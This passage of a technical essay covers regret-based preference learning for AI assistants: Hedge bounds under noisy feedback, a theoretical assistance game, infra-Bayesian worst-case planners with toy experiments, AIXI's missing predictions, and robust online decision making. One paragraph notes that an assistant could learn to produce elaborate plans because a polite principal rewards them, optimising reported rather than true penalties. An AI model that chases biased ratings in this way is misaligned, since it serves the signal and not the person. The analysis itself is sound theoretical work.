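The guarantee is weak if every rule on the list is poor. If the best of the ten rules has an average penalty of 0.6, the bound allows the assistant an average of 0.634. The list can be long when the principal scores everything, since going from ten rules to a million raises the bound only from 34 to 83. But when the principal scores one plan a day, the bound for a million rules is far above 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

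The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes the starting weights as a prior over the candidates and recommends equal weights if nothing is known. These weights matter less than a prior over values does. For a candidate with starting weight w, the same proof gives a bound of ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8, so lowering the starting weight from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bound from 34 to 68. A weight that starts at zero stays at zero, as it would under Bayes' rule.

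The main requirement is that the score have a limited range. A theorem restated in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) implies that the bound grows in proportion to that range. If one bad day could do 100 points of harm, the bound would be 3,400. So the builder needs a limit on how bad things can get, as with minimax regret.

Noise in the score does little damage. Suppose each true penalty is 0 or 1, and the principal reports the wrong one 10% of the time at random. The reported gaps between rules are then 80% of the true gaps on average, so the bound on the true shortfall rises from 34 to 34/0.8, or about 42. A learner with a vacuous prior would make no progress on the same reports. The regret guarantee avoids this problem because it averages over all the ways the errors could fall, and long runs of misleading reports are too rare to affect the average much.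 In an unlucky run, the assistant would follow the misleading reports.

The builder still has to assume that the reports are right more often than chance by some margin. If they were right only 51% of the time, the bound would be about 1,700, more than the assistant could lose in 1,000 days. The errors also must not favour particular rules. If the principal is polite about plans that look elaborate, the assistant will learn to produce elaborate plans, and its guarantee will hold for the reported penalties but may not hold for the true ones.

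### A guarantee for the assistance game

In an assistance game, the human's actions are also signals, and the two players have to work out what those signals mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players can do this over repeated rounds without any prior over preferences. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, and each round has three steps.

1. The human sees this round's preference and acts.
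2. The assistant sees the human's action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see how large it is.

Suppose a guest can press one of two buttons, after which the assistant brings coffee, tea or juice. The reward is 1 for the right drink and 0 for a wrong one. Over 1,000 visits, the guest wants coffee 500 times, tea 300 times and juice 200 times. The best pair of policies uses one button for coffee and the other for tea, and earns a total reward of 800.

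*Assistance regret* compares the players with this best pair. If π_H is the human's policy, π_A the assistant's and θ_t the preference in round t, it is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \text{(total reward earned)}$$

The factor α scales down the benchmark. In the main theorems, α is 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, so the drinks pair has to approach 506 instead of 800.

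The discount arises because the best policy is hard to compute. The assistant's policy works like a menu from which the human picks whatever suits the current preference. With many preferences and few actions, finding the best menu is at least as hard as choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can beat this factor in the assistance game either, unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. With two buttons and three drinks, a computer can try every menu, so the limit matters only for large games.

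If the players have arranged nothing in advance, regret against the discounted benchmark grows roughly as T^{3/4} over T rounds, so halving the average regret per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If they share a codebook that translates strings of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, √T is the best possible rate. Whether the players can reach it without the codebook is an open question.

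These rates can hide large constants. With ten actions for each player, the first bound contains a factor of 100 from the numbers of actions alone. If the proof's unspecified constant is about 1, the bound exceeds the total possible reward until the players have played more than 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the numbers of actions may not be tight.

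The human runs an algorithm that uses all past preferences to plan policies for both players, then follows the human's policy. The algorithm rarely changes its plan. The assistant keeps a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action, and each learner can follow a target that changes occasionally. The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards. After each change of plan, the human can use the codebook to communicate the new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it.

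The theorems cover only users who plan the assistant's half of the game, which an ordinary user won't do. If a user has fixed habits, the assistant's learners still approach the best response to those habits, but the habits may be poor signals of what the user wants. For example, someone who always presses the left button will mostly get coffee, even when they want something else.

The stronger assumption is that the assistant sees the exact reward after every round. This removes the cause of stalling, because the assistant then knows how much the human valued the result, even for a drink the guest has only just received. The nearest practical equivalent is a rating button, but people may rate mistakenly or out of politeness, as with any other feedback.

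### When preferences respond to the assistant

The theorems also require that the preferences don't depend on earlier play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which they do, because an opponent who has seen all previous rounds picks the guest's next preference. With two buttons and three drinks, the opponent can always pick a drink that the players have at most a 50% chance of getting right, because they randomise independently. The best pair in hindsight gets at least two thirds of the rounds right, since it can give up on whichever drink came up least. The players therefore fall behind that pair by an average of at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

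This example measures regret against the full benchmark. With the discount, two thirds becomes 0.42, which is below 0.5, so the example doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee. With ten drinks and nine buttons, the discounted benchmark is at least 0.57 and the players can still earn no more than 0.5, so the weaker guarantee fails too.

Real guests don't try to defeat the assistant, but their preferences can still depend on past play, as when a guest tires of whatever they drank last. The result means that no guarantee can cover every such guest, though an assistant might do well with this one. This dependence also makes the benchmark harder to interpret, as *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) notes about regret in general. A pair that served coffee every day would have made the guest tired of coffee, so its score on the preferences that actually occurred differs from the score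 it would have earned.

### Planning for the worst environment

In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, a learner keeps a set of hypotheses and plans for the worst of them. It differs from ordinary maximin in how the learner updates. Each hypothesis has a probability distribution and an offset. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the learner adds what its plan would have earned in them to the offset.

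This helps a learner with a vacuous prior in the A/B case, where each answer is right with probability 0.9. Suppose the learner plans to hand over whatever the principal names, and the principal names A. Under the member that puts all its probability on B, this answer had probability 0.1. With probability 0.9, the principal would have named B and the plan would have earned 1, so this member's offset is 0.9.

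| Member | Value of handing over A | Value of handing over B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of A | 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Certain of B | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 = 1 |
| Worst case | 0.9 | 0 |

The learner hands over A, as planned, although Bayes' rule would still leave its probability for A anywhere from 0 to 1. The offsets build this commitment into the learner's beliefs, so it keeps to a plan that a maximin learner would otherwise abandon. But they can't make it adopt a plan that maximin rejects at the start. For the lunchtime meeting, obeying an answer that is 90% reliable is worth −0.1 if the move is bad, so the learner still does nothing.

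In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options. In one test, option 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and option 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always picks option 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. It would do so even if option 1 gave more reward every time, because past steps don't limit what can happen at the next one. Each comparison agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a flat prior over the allowed combinations would also pick option 2.

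In a second test, the agent had to learn which of two options paid more. One paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance was 1% and that each run had 100 steps. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which option paid more, but no prior over whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected reward.

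| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learned which option had the higher reward and then avoided it. This worked well in risky worlds, but in safe ones the agent picked the worse option about 99% of the time. The Bayesian agent that did so badly had a very inaccurate prior. In a risky world, the higher-reward option is worth 0.7 − 10, or −9.3, per step, so a Bayesian agent that has identified this option will avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A single prior with a 5% chance of risk would have protected the agent about as well, with a similar loss in safe worlds.

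Aryal and colleagues also tested a game in which a predictor puts $10 in a box if it expects the agent to leave a separate $1 on the table. The agent left the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. The agent knew the game's full structure in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

### Reading missing predictions as ignorance

A builder doesn't always have to choose the set of distributions by hand. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) derives one from gaps in the learner's own predictions. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers a vast range of hypotheses computed by programs and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the agent's probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1.

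Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. Suppose the predictions give coffee 0.5 and tea 0.3, with no other drinks possible. The missing 0.2 could belong to either, so coffee's probability ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. A contaminated prior with 20% contamination gives the same set of probabilities. The agent then judges each policy by its lowest expected utility over that set.

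The two interpretations often give the same values. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is worth 0, the same as death. They give different values when, for example, the agent receives 1 or 2 per step, each step counts half as much as the one before, and going for 2 carries a 50% chance that the predictions stop. If stopping means death, always going for 2 is worth 2/3, and always taking 1 is worth 1. If stopping means ignorance, the agent still expects at least 1 at every later step, so always going for 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy.

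For suitable non-negative utility functions, a program can also approximate the worst-case value ever more closely from below. The death interpretation can lack this advantage when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that treating the gaps as ignorance doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst, since the agent could instead rescale its predictions to add up to 1. Their agent also knows its utility function from the start, so it is ignorant about the world, not about anyone's values.

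### When worst-case planners learn

A worst-case planner can learn if it has several partial models and can use evidence to distinguish them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of this. Each model in the paper allows a set of outcome distributions for each action. At each step, the environment can pick any distribution in the set, even in response to the learner's past choices. For example, one model might be that coffee pleases this guest at least 70% of the time, with no restriction on tea. Another might be that tea pleases them at least 80% of the time, with no restriction on coffee.

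The benchmark for each true model is the best average that the model guarantees, which here is 0.7 for the coffee model and 0.8 for the tea model. If both are true, a learner with low regret on every model must average close to 0.8 or better. It can do so without a full description of the guest, even if the guest's tastes vary in any way the models allow.

Appel and Kosoy find out which models hold with a method that resembles a betting market. Each model has a bettor, who gains money when the market's predictions fall outside what the model allows and the model turns out to be right. The total amount of money is fixed, so a true model's bettor can't keep winning, and the predictions have to come to fit the model. If one round's error is scaled to be at most 1, then with 1,000 models and 99% confidence, the total prediction error for a true model stays below about 12 however long the learner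 continues. The bettors' starting money plays the same role as the starting weights in Hedge.

Good predictions aren't always enough. If any of infinitely many arrangements of the principal's day could be the only good one, and trying a bad one reveals nothing about the others, no learner can reliably find the good one in any fixed number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy give a condition that separates such cases from learnable ones. Roughly, a learner must be able to choose actions that either do nearly as well as a model guarantees or help to test that model. Even when learning is possible, it may take too much computation to be practical, and their algorithm for tasks with several steps is not efficient.

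This approach also fails if the model allows any outcome after any action, because the best average reward it can guarantee is then the lowest possible one. Every learner meets that benchmark, including one that never pleases the principal. More feedback doesn't help, because no observation can conflict with such a model. The learner does better only if its list also contains a true model that rules out some outcomes.

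Hedge works with unrestricted penalties because its performance is measured against its own candidates' scores, with no particular level of reward guaranteed. That benchmark is much harder to meet when each choice affects the situations that follow. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, in some such tasks, regret against the best plan in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. They avoid this by using the guaranteed average as their benchmark.
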